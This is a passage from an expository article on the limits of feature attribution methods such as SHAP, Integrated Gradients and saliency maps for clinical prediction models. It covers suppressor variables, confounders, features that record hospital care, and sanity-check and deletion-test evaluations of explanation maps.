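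Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once the depth has a known limit. Günther and colleagues also show that collecting explanations for many patients doesn't fix the problem, because a sufficiently flexible model can match any finite number of them and still behave in any way on other inputs. This matters because people often average SHAP values over a whole dataset to try to understand the model as a whole.

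Under their strict standard, an explanation that makes some behavior unlikely without excluding it is uninformative. They leave a probabilistic version to future work. Their theorems cover only tabular data, such as laboratory values, not images. They still consider uninformative explanations useful for finding bugs, where a wrong lead does little harm. For high-stakes uses, they propose giving the recipient additional information, such as how complex the model is or how stable its gradient is near the patient's data.

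### Asking the model directly

The theorems limit what one can infer from a map, but anyone who can run the model can often test its behavior directly. For example, one can check whether the score falls when lactate drops from 4 to 3.5 by changing that value, running the model again and comparing the two scores. Testing a whole range of changes takes more runs.

The harder part is deciding which features to change, by how much, and what else should change with them. For example, lowering lactate without changing blood acidity may describe a patient who could not exist, and the network's score for such a patient is of little interest.

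According to Günther's team, knowing the smallest change that would turn off an alarm is informative even for very complex models, because no smaller change can turn it off. But practical search programs usually find some change that works, with no guarantee that it is the smallest.

Users sometimes want a map to show a change that would alter the decision, and they also want similar patients to get similar maps. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method can always do both. Suppose an alarm sounds when a feature is between −1 and 1, and only small changes are feasible. Raising the feature would stop the alarm for a patient at 0.9, and lowering it would stop the alarm for a patient at −0.9, so their attributions need opposite signs. If the attribution changes smoothly between them, it must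 be zero for some value in between, and a patient with that value gets no direction. If patients near the middle can also reach either edge, that patient could have stopped the alarm but isn't shown how. One solution is to report several attributions, one for each way to change the decision.

### Same predictions, different maps

The models discussed so far would make different predictions for some realistic patient. Two networks can also make the same prediction for every real patient and still have completely different maps.

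Consider a model whose score is simply the lactate value, although its inputs also include systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure. Suppose the hospital's software calculates the mean as one third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic. Now add this term to the score:

10 · (systolic/3 + 2 · diastolic/3 − mean)

Adding the term changes none of the predictions, because it is zero for every patient in the records. But for a patient with a lactate of 4 and a pressure of 90/60, compared with a baseline of 1 and 120/80, Integrated Gradients now gives −100 to systolic pressure, −133 to diastolic pressure, +233 to mean pressure and only +3 to lactate. The attributions still add up to 3, so they pass a completeness check. The map is right in the sense that the new score would change if the systolic pressure changed and the mean did not, but that never happens.

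In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) use the same trick on a loan model that relies mainly on the applicant's sex. After they add a redundant input, the tax paid, which is a fixed share of income, the map suggests that the model relies on finances. They then prove that such manipulation is possible in general for gradients, gradient times input and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Real data vary in far fewer directions than there are input features, because features such as neighboring pixels tend to change together. Training fixes the model's behavior only along those directions, so a second model can match the first on all real data while its slopes in the remaining directions follow almost any chosen picture. The map can match that picture more closely when the data vary in fewer directions.

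The theorem only guarantees that a suitable function exists, so Anders and colleagues also trained networks to produce a map of their choice. These networks gave a map in the shape of the number 42 for images throughout the test sets, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered network could manipulate the maps from gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. As a defense, they propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real data vary. This made manipulation considerably harder, but estimating those directions took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for a set of very small photographs.

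When a network chooses between classes, its probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can depend on the image, in which case it can change the gradients of the scores arbitrarily. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with a network whose heat maps kept highlighting the upper left corner when computed from the scores, but were unaffected when computed from the probabilities. A brain-tumor network that picks one of three types has this problem, but an X-ray network that turns each finding's score into its own probability does not, because any change to the score would change the probability.

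Changing the image while leaving the network alone can also change the map. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered photographs almost imperceptibly. The network's output stayed almost the same, but a photograph of a dog got the heat map of a cat. This worked for all six methods they tried. They attribute the effect to how sharply the network's function curves, and prove that the gradient's direction cannot change much over a short distance if the curvature is low. Smoothing the network's kinks when computing the map, or using SmoothGrad, made the maps harder to manipulate. All these alterations took a deliberate search, so they don't show how often ordinary noise in a scan would have such an effect.

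But maps can also differ without tampering. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, can make equivalent predictions and still get different attributions. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a related result about ranking features by their overall importance. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. If two features are so closely correlated that either could replace the other, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on the second. A ranking that accurately reflects each model must then change between runs. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable, but the two features end up tied.

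A tie may be correct when the data can't separate two features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) goes further and scores groups of features, after proving that individual attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. In the blood pressure example, the contributions of the three pressures add up to zero, as they did before anyone altered the model.

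## Why a heavily weighted feature need not be a cause or a sign of the disease

A map with none of the problems in the last section would show exactly how the network's score depends on each feature, but a doctor wants to know about the patient. A very accurate network can depend heavily on a feature that is neither a cause nor a sign of the disease.

### A feature that helps without being informative

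An example that Martin and Haufe (2026) use in *cc-Shapley* shows how this happens. Patients should fast before a blood test for diabetes, but some eat breakfast anyway. In a simplified version, 15% of patients have diabetes, half of all patients eat, whether or not they have diabetes, and

glucose = 90 + 40 · diabetes + breakfast

Here "diabetes" is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the others, and "breakfast" is the rise in glucose from eating, either 40 mg/dL or 0. There are only three possible readings:

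| | Fasted | Ate breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 90 | 130 |
| Diabetes | 130 | 170 |

A reading of 130 could come from diabetes or from breakfast. Of the patients with that reading, 15% have diabetes, the same share as among all patients, so the doctor has learned nothing from it. A model that sees only glucose does best by calling all of them healthy, and it misses half of the people with diabetes. A model that sees only breakfast does no better than one that sees nothing. A model that sees both can subtract:

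score = (glucose − breakfast − 90) / 40

This score is 1 for everyone with diabetes and 0 for everyone else. Breakfast gets as large a weight as glucose, with the opposite sign, although knowing who ate doesn't by itself help predict who has diabetes. Breakfast is a suppressor, a feature that isn't associated with the outcome but that a model uses to remove noise from another feature.

Suppose a healthy woman who ate breakfast has a glucose reading of 130. With a healthy, fasting person as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives +1 to glucose and −1 to breakfast. The map is correct, because changing her breakfast entry to 0 while leaving her glucose at 130 would raise her score from 0 to 1. Actually skipping breakfast would not have raised her score, because her glucose would then have been 90 and her score would still be 0. Nor does the −1 mean that breakfast protects against diabetes.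 Subtracting breakfast cancels its effect on glucose, so the score does not depend on whether she ate. For this reason, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question what it means to say that a model "uses" such a feature.

Age could be a suppressor variable. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so if a disease raises blood pressure but is equally common at all ages, a model can detect it better by comparing each patient's pressure with the normal value for their age. Sex could work the same way for a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, according to Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. The model would use sex to give a man and a woman with the same condition the same score, but a clinician who sees sex highlighted might wrongly conclude that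 the disease is more common in one sex, or that the model discriminates.

Exposure affects the brightness of a whole X-ray image. A network could correct for this by comparing the brightness of a suspicious spot in the lung with that of the shoulder. A faithful map would then highlight the shoulder, and a radiologist might think the network was using a shortcut. Unlike a shortcut, the correction could keep working at other hospitals.

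### How general the problem is

Brain researchers often train a linear model to tell two mental states apart and then read its weights as a map of the brain regions involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned against this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They imagine a surgeon who uses such a map to decide where to cut and could spare the wrong tissue, because a channel can have a large weight without carrying the signal, or a small weight despite carrying it.

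In one of their examples, the first channel averages 1.5 in one state and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. Noise affects both channels, and when it pushes one up it tends to push the other down. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output correlates at 0.92 with the true state, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second. Both weights are positive, so one can't recognize a suppressor by the sign of its weight.

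For linear models, Haufe and Meinecke's team also found a remedy. The weights describe how to combine the measurements to recover the mental state, but a surgeon needs to know how the state shows up in the measurements. They prove that one can get from the first description to the second with the covariance between each feature and the model's output:

pattern of feature i = covariance(xᵢ, score) / variance(score)

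In the diabetes example, this gives 40 for glucose and 0 for breakfast, which is how much diabetes raises each. The weights and the patterns are proportional only if the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, which is rare in brain recordings. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it, under the name "Haufe transformation", before interpreting a model of brain connections.

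Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out what many newer attribution methods do with a suppressor. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, they take two features with correlated noise, only one of which is associated with the outcome, and derive a formula for each method's result on the best possible classifier. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP all give credit to the suppressor. So does LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. For the healthy woman who ate breakfast, and for the score above, some of the results are:

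| Method | Glucose | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, per mg/dL | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients from a healthy, fasting baseline | +1 | −1 |
| SHAP, compared with all patients | +0.35 | −0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| Pattern | 40 | 0 |

Permutation importance is the increase in the model's average squared error when one shuffles a feature's values among patients. Like the pattern, it describes the model as a whole. For this patient, SHAP attributes more of the prediction to breakfast than to glucose.

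Breakfast also comes out as important in faithfulness tests that delete or replace features. If we set breakfast to 0 for everyone, all healthy people who ate breakfast get a score of 1, and the model gets 42.5% of patients wrong. A method that highlights breakfast therefore does well on such a test. The test is a fair measure of faithfulness, but passing it is not evidence that the highlighted feature is related to the disease.

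Searching for the smallest change that would alter the decision has the same problem. Suppose the model diagnoses diabetes when its score is above 0.5. For a patient with diabetes who fasted, the smallest change that brings the score down to the cutoff is to lower glucose by 10 and raise breakfast by 10, but advising the patient to eat a little breakfast would be medically useless.

The methods that assign no importance to the suppressor include the pattern and a few others that use the correlations in the training data, while most of the other methods use only the model. No calculation on the model alone could identify the suppressor, because the same weights would mean something different if glucose and breakfast were independent. Wilming and Kieslich's team studied a linear problem with two features, and they note that real suppressors are unlikely to be perfectly uncorrelated with the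 outcome.

It is less clear how often suppressors get large weights in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) investigated this in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, using five minutes of recordings from electrodes inside the brain of a resting epilepsy patient. They divided the recording into short trials, randomly labeled each one A or B, and added an artificial signal to the A trials at some of the 38 usable electrodes, so they knew which electrodes should matter. Linear classifiers gave weight to electrodes without the signal, but mainly when the signal was weak. In most cases, these electrodes were unlikely to rank in the top ten by weight.

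This suggests that large weights on uninformative features are less common than the theory might suggest. But the background activity came from a single patient, and the added signal was unrelated to the correlations in that activity. The researchers also say it is hard to tell whether a real problem resembles one of the safe cases, since nobody knows the strength and spread of the true signal in advance.

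### Confounders, colliders and shared weight

Most features that a good model relies on are associated with the outcome, but the association can arise in several ways. Suppose a model predicts lung cancer partly from yellow stains on the patient's fingers. Smoking is a confounder because it causes both the stains and the cancer. The stains are a useful sign, and a faithful map will highlight them, but removing them would not prevent cancer. (A hospital's marker on an X-ray can predict disease in the same way.) If the model also gets an accurate record of how much each patient smoked, the stains add nothing to the prediction and their weight can fall to zero. A feature's weight therefore depends partly on which other inputs the developers included.

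A large attribution is compatible with any of these:

| The feature's relation to the outcome | Example | Is it associated with the outcome on its own? | Would changing it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Smoking, for lung cancer | Yes | Yes |
| Effect | A glucose reading, for diabetes | Yes | No |
| Linked by a confounder | Stained fingers, for lung cancer | Yes | No |
| Suppressor | Breakfast, for diabetes | No | No |

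Suppressors become useful through a collider, a variable that two others both influence. For example, diabetes and breakfast both raise glucose. They are unrelated among all patients, but among those with a glucose reading of 130, everyone who fasted has diabetes and nobody who ate does. Looking only at patients with the same value of a collider creates an association that doesn't exist in the whole group.

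Choosing which patients to include can do the same. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* describes a comparison of two kinds of fluid for sepsis, albumin and crystalloids, in which researchers find patients by their billing codes. Albumin is expensive, so patients who get it are more likely to have a sepsis code. Those who get crystalloids have a code only if they are severely ill. The code is a collider because it depends on both treatment and severity. Among patients with a code, those who got albumin are less ill to begin with, so albumin looks better than it is. A model trained on these patients could learn to lower the scores of those who got albumin, and a faithful map would show this.

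Models that make the same predictions can also divide the weight differently among correlated features, as with the three blood pressures in the last section. If a hospital records lactate twice, once from the laboratory and once from a bedside device, and the two always agree, weights of 3 and −2 give the same predictions as 1 and 0, but the −2 makes high lactate on the bedside device seem to protect the patient. Some training methods penalize large weights, which tends to spread the weight evenly. With ten copies of lactate, each would get a tenth of the weight and could look unimportant, even if lactate were the best predictor in the record. A small or negative weight is therefore weak evidence that a feature isn't a sign of the disease.

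Suppose a bedside value and a laboratory value carry the same information, and the model uses only the laboratory value. The credit SHAP gives each one depends on how it replaces features that are left out. If it uses values from randomly chosen patients, the bedside value gets no credit, which correctly describes the model. If it uses values inferred from the remaining features, either measurement is enough to infer the other, so each gets half the credit. This better describes what the two measurements reveal about the patient, but it credits a feature that the model doesn't use. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only if the features are independent.

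### Features that record care

Hospital records describe what doctors did as well as what was wrong with the patient. In a talk, Caruana (2017) described a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. One of the methods learned simple rules, including that patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying.

Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports their explanation that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and go to a doctor sooner. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care, and this works so well that fewer of them die than in the general population. The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the team judged them too risky to use on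 patients and chose a simpler method, logistic regression. Caruana argued that the networks had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and he worried about other bad patterns that the rules had not revealed.

Suppose that with ordinary care, pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 20% of patients with asthma. Every patient with asthma gets intensive care, which reduces their risk of death to 5%. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict a 10% risk for patients without asthma and a 5% risk for those with it. If the hospital then uses these predictions to decide who can do without intensive care, it will choose the patients with asthma, and 20% of them will die.

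A faithful map would show asthma lowering the risk, which is true of both the model and the records. In a sense asthma even *caused* the lower death rate, through the treatment it led to. But the doctor deciding on that treatment needs to know each patient's risk with and without it, and neither the prediction nor the map provides this.

The frequency of lactate tests in circEWS also records care, as does the hour of a test. Agniel and colleagues reported in 2018 that the time of day when doctors order a test predicts whether a patient dies, in some cases better than the result does. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains how hospital routine can produce this finding. Staff collect most blood samples early in the morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds three or four hours later. A test at an unusual hour often means that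 staff are worried about the patient. The same review describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that it arose at least partly because staff tested sicker patients more often.

Sick patients can be tested much more often than healthy ones. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Anesthesiologists grade patients' general health before an operation. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients in class 1.

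Filling in missing values doesn't necessarily hide which tests were done. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate model to fill gaps in 39 laboratory measurements, and reports that its prediction model could still partly detect which tests staff had done. A map of such a model might highlight potassium when the useful information is that someone ordered a potassium test. Canceling the test would lower the predicted risk without helping the patient. Treatments visible in an image, such as a chest drain on an X-ray, raise the same problem.

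A prognostic model can still legitimately use features that are neither causes nor signs of the disease. Stained fingers, the hour of a blood test or a history of asthma can help predict how many beds a hospital will need next week or how likely a patient is to survive, as long as care continues as before. Restricting the model to causes would usually make these forecasts worse. Using such features becomes a problem when someone uses the model to change the care its predictions depend on, or treats a highlighted feature in the hope of improving the outcome.

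### Should an important feature have to be associated with the outcome?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues propose that attribution methods should have the statistical association property, which means that every feature a method marks as important is associated with the outcome. They argue that people already assume this when they use maps to check a model against medical knowledge, look for new risk factors or choose what to treat. By this standard, a map that highlights breakfast is wrong because breakfast is not associated with the outcome.

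Arguably, a faithful map should still show whatever the model uses, including breakfast. If a healthy patient eats but tells the nurse that she fasted, the model receives a glucose of 130 and a breakfast value of 0 and wrongly diagnoses diabetes. A developer who wants to know which inputs the hospital must record carefully needs a map that highlights breakfast. If the map gave breakfast a score of zero, the developer might drop the question to save time, and the model would fail.

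No method can satisfy both requirements for this model. Under the axiom behind Integrated Gradients, if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature must get credit. An input with a glucose of 130 and a breakfast of 40 has a score of 0, and the same input with a breakfast of 0 has a score of 1. Breakfast must therefore get credit under the axiom, which violates the association property.

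Haufe's team accept that different users need different explanations. A developer, for example, may want to find all the features a model uses and remove the rest, and they say no current method can also answer the different questions of a physician or a regulator. The demand is therefore a reasonable condition for claims about patients but a poor one for claims about the model.

Even for claims about patients, association is a weak requirement, which stained fingers, asthma and the hour of a blood test all meet. It can also exclude relevant features, because Haufe and colleagues test each feature separately. Suppose a disease affects exactly those people who carry one of two gene variants but not both, and half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine who has it. Martin and Haufe accept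 that testing features one at a time misses such combinations, which is part of the reason for their method.

### Two methods that use more than the model

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the pattern method to non-linear networks with a method called PatternLocal. PatternLocal first approximates the network near one patient with a linear model, using LIME or a similar method. It then computes the covariance between each feature and the linear model's output over the training data, giving more weight to patients who resemble this one.

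Their example has three measurements, x₁ = a + noise, x₂ = b − noise, and x₃ = noise. The label depends on whether a and b have the same sign, so the ideal score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). For a patient with a = 2 and b = 1, the slopes for the three measurements are 1, 2 and 1, so the gradient gives x₃, which is pure noise, as much weight as x₁. PatternLocal gives x₃ zero weight, because the noise raises x₁ and x₃ and lowers x₂, which makes its covariance with the linear model that has these slopes proportional to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

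This calculation uses covariances from the whole population. In a very small neighborhood, the measurements vary almost independently and by about the same amount, so the covariances just give back the slopes 1, 2 and 1. The neighborhood must be wide enough to show how the features vary together but narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which noisy background pixels act as suppressors, and compared its maps with the pixels that actually carried information. It clearly beat the other attribution methods on the nonlinear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, it did no better than simple edge detectors, which don't use the network. On brain scans with artificial lesions, the edge detectors failed in the examples shown, and PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better than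 LIME's. The researchers had tuned every method's settings against known correct answers, which are not available for a real clinical network.

PatternLocal doesn't need a causal diagram, but it needs representative training data close to each case, with the images aligned so that a given region shows the same thing in each. It also can't distinguish causes from other associated features. Stained fingers would covary with the model's output, so PatternLocal would still assign them importance.

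cc-Shapley, Martin and Haufe's method, uses causal knowledge to avoid the false associations that colliders create. Consider a patient with diabetes who fasted and has a glucose of 130. Knowing both facts raises the probability of diabetes from 15% to 100%, a difference of 0.85. Ordinary Shapley values consider both orders in which one could learn the facts. Whichever comes first changes nothing and the second adds 0.85, so glucose and fasting each get an average of 0.425. Fasting appears to be as strong a sign of diabetes as glucose.

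cc-Shapley treats the fact already known as something an experimenter has *set* rather than observed. If someone had set the patient's glucose to 130, say with an infusion, learning that she had fasted would reveal nothing about diabetes, so fasting gets 0. If someone had made her fast, a reading of 130 would still reveal diabetes, so glucose keeps its 0.425. Knowing that she fasted still helps the prediction, but cc-Shapley credits glucose for this. One drawback is that the attributions no longer add up to 0.85.

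Martin and Haufe also simulated patients for whom a model predicts type 2 diabetes from glucose, long-term blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). Ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI look protective, although it goes with a higher risk of diabetes both in the simulation and in reality. A high BMI raises glucose even without diabetes, so among patients with the same glucose level, those with a high BMI are less likely to have diabetes. With cc-Shapley, a high BMI counted towards a prediction of diabetes, as expected.

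Computing these values requires a diagram of which variables influence which. Software can sometimes infer the diagram under strong assumptions, but drawing it generally takes expert knowledge. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences several of the variables. That is hard to believe in intensive care, where a doctor's impression of a patient affects both tests and treatment and often appears nowhere in the data. The amount of computing grows quickly with the number of features. With 20 features, there are 524,288 sets of other features to consider for each one, and most sets require training two new models. The method cannot yet be used on images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next.

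cc-Shapley trains its own models of the outcome, so its scores describe what the features show about patients, not how a particular hospital's network works. The scores also don't identify treatments, because the method sets the other features by experiment but only observes the one being scored. A related method, do-Shapley, sets that feature too. In the diabetes example, do-Shapley gives both glucose and breakfast a score of zero, because changing either would not change whether the patient has diabetes.

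## Tests of whether maps depend on the model and stay stable

If a map highlights the shoulder on a chest X-ray, the network may be using the shoulder to correct for exposure or as a shortcut, or it may not be using it at all. In the last case, the map is wrong about the network. Researchers look for such errors in three ways. They replace the network's weights with random numbers and check that the map changes. They hide the highlighted parts of the input and check that the network's score changes. They also retrain the network, or alter the input very slightly, and check that the map stays roughly the same.

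### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the first test. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that looks the same with random weights can't reveal anything the network learned. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
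3. Do the same with the layer before it, keep the last layer random, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A common measure for the last step is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch. It is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structural similarity.

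Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on a large network for photographs and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by a Grad-CAM map.

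In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions changed almost immediately. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. For example, two black background pixels might have a value of 0, and two pixels in a white digit might have values of 0.9 and 0.8. If the trained network's gradients for the digit pixels are 0.4 and −0.5, the products are 0.36 and −0.40. Random weights might change these gradients to −0.5 and 0.4, giving products of −0.45 and 0.32. The background gets 0 both times, so a map of absolute values still shows the digit, although both signs have flipped.

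In a second version of the test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorized arbitrary labels and does no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and someone could easily mistake that map for a sensible explanation.

The maps that changed least looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues show how an untrained network can produce the same effect. In a network with one layer of filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but different units are active at an edge, so the gradient changes.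 A crisp outline of the heart on a saliency map may therefore come from the X-ray and the network's design rather than from training.

### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. In most of the pictures Adebayo's team used, one object fills the middle and determines the label, so a correct map of the trained network should highlight that object. An untrained network may also respond mainly to the object, because there is little else in the picture. The two maps can therefore look alike even if the method works perfectly.

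Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct maps for trained and untrained networks had to differ. In one, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in a single image, and the label depended only on the espresso. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one. In another, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Guided backpropagation again gave clearly different maps, so it passed the test on both tasks. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a map should depend on the network, but they suspect that the test is too weak to show which of two methods is better. Their objection seems less serious for chest X-rays, where a small abnormality appears among the ribs, heart and diaphragm, and an untrained network has not learned to single it out.

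Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise gets an excellent score on these checks. A method that ignored the network and drew a new random pattern each time would produce maps with almost nothing in common before and after the network's weights are randomized. Plain gradient maps are speckled, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may just be noise.

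Randomizing the upper layers also changes a network less than one might expect. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder's team randomized a single layer near the top of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should stay similar too. Even without skip connections, the regions that were most active before randomization will usually matter most afterwards, because strong activity in the lower, still trained layers tends to dominate. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into one unit through random weights, and every activation in the first group is at least five times as large as any in the second. By a theorem in the paper, when the first group's total is positive, the second group's total exceeds it at most about 6% of the time. The problem mostly disappears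 once every layer is random.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) likewise calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. For example, if the gradient passes, a method that reverses the gradient's ranking also passes, even though it marks the least important pixels as the most important.

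The test results also depend on how the random weights are drawn, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021).

### Hiding the highlighted features

Guided backpropagation did badly when Binder's team randomized the network, but it did better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when they hid parts of the image. They blurred the 30 patches with the highest attributions one after another, and the network's output fell faster with guided backpropagation's patches than with those from the other three methods.

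This is a form of the deletion test, which Akter and colleagues also used on their brain-tumor network. The test hides parts of the input in order of attribution, highest first, and a good map gives a low average probability. The insertion test restores the parts in the same order, so a good map gives a high average. A map should at least do better than a random order, because a network may perform poorly on any damaged image, as perhaps happened with the pituitary tumors in that study.

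The result depends on what replaces the hidden parts. Poolpol and colleagues showed this with their breast MRI network, which classifies each breast as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They used 116 test cases, hid 5% of the patches at a time and tried four kinds of replacement. Black and white patches were ten standard deviations below or above the average brightness, outside the range of the test images. A third option was the darkest value in the image itself. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the hidden patches inside the transformer, so that it computes its answer from the remaining ones. The average probabilities were as follows, and lower is better:

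| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value in image | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM hardly beat random deletion, and the confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, it was far better than random deletion. Grad-CAM's result barely changes from column to column, while that of random deletion changes a lot. Black patches seem to ruin the prediction wherever they are placed. A network that ignored the image would give the correct class a probability of one third, averaged across the three classes. Random deletion already reaches 0.355, which leaves little room for a good map to do better.

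A researcher who tried only black patches might have concluded that Grad-CAM was useless for this network. Grad-CAM also beat a random order on the insertion test with attention masking, scoring 0.637 against 0.505. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM on every version of the deletion test, although it discards less information about the gradients. The network classified only 57% of the test cases correctly, and the ranking might differ for a more accurate network. Poolpol's team reply that a map should be as faithful to a weak network as to a strong one.

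### Training again after hiding features

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost in a deletion test is lost because the altered images differ from those the network was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average color. A network trained on intact photographs classified 0.5% of the altered photographs correctly, compared with 76.68% of intact ones. A new network trained on altered photographs classified 63.53% of them correctly. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the first network had never learned to use it in that form.

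Hooker's team proposed a test called remove-and-retrain. It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average color, then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should fall faster than when pixels are replaced in random order. The test takes a lot of computation. Comparing 18 ways of ranking pixels on three sets of photographs required 540 altered datasets and five networks for each. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random. SmoothGrad's averaging didn't help either, but squaring the maps before averaging them helped a great deal.

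Retraining also changes what the test measures. The map describes the original network, but the test measures the accuracy of a new one. That accuracy shows how much information about the label remains in the altered inputs, and less about what the original network used. Suppose a hospital records lactate twice, once in the laboratory and once at the bedside, and the original network uses only the laboratory value. A perfect map will highlight that value, but removing it may not reduce accuracy at all, because the new network can learn to use the bedside value.

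Hooker and colleagues' demonstration has a similar problem. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label, and tested a deliberately bad ranking that put the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12. With retraining, it did not fall until they reached the informative four, which they take as proof that retraining gives the right answer. But all 16 features share a common source of noise, so a model can use the 12 "uninformative" features as suppressors to cancel that noise, like breakfast in the diabetes example. The original model very likely did. In that case, the test without retraining correctly showed that the model relied on those features, while the test with retraining measured how much information about the label remained in the data.

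Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the test also rewards blurry maps. They compared two ways of removing half the pixels from photographs of birds, neither of which used a network to choose the pixels. A retrained network was 71% accurate when scattered pixels were removed, but 28% accurate when a single random rectangle was removed. The network can estimate a scattered missing pixel from its neighbors, but it can't recover a large missing area such as the bird's head. Blurring ordinary saliency maps before the test improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the network.

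They also prove that a map can get a better result after losing all its information about the network. Suppose an image has two pixels and the label depends only on the first. One network uses the first pixel and another uses the second, and their maps show this correctly. If we replace both maps with one that always ranks the first pixel higher, the new map contains no information about either network. But it gets a better result, because removing its top pixel always destroys the information about the label.

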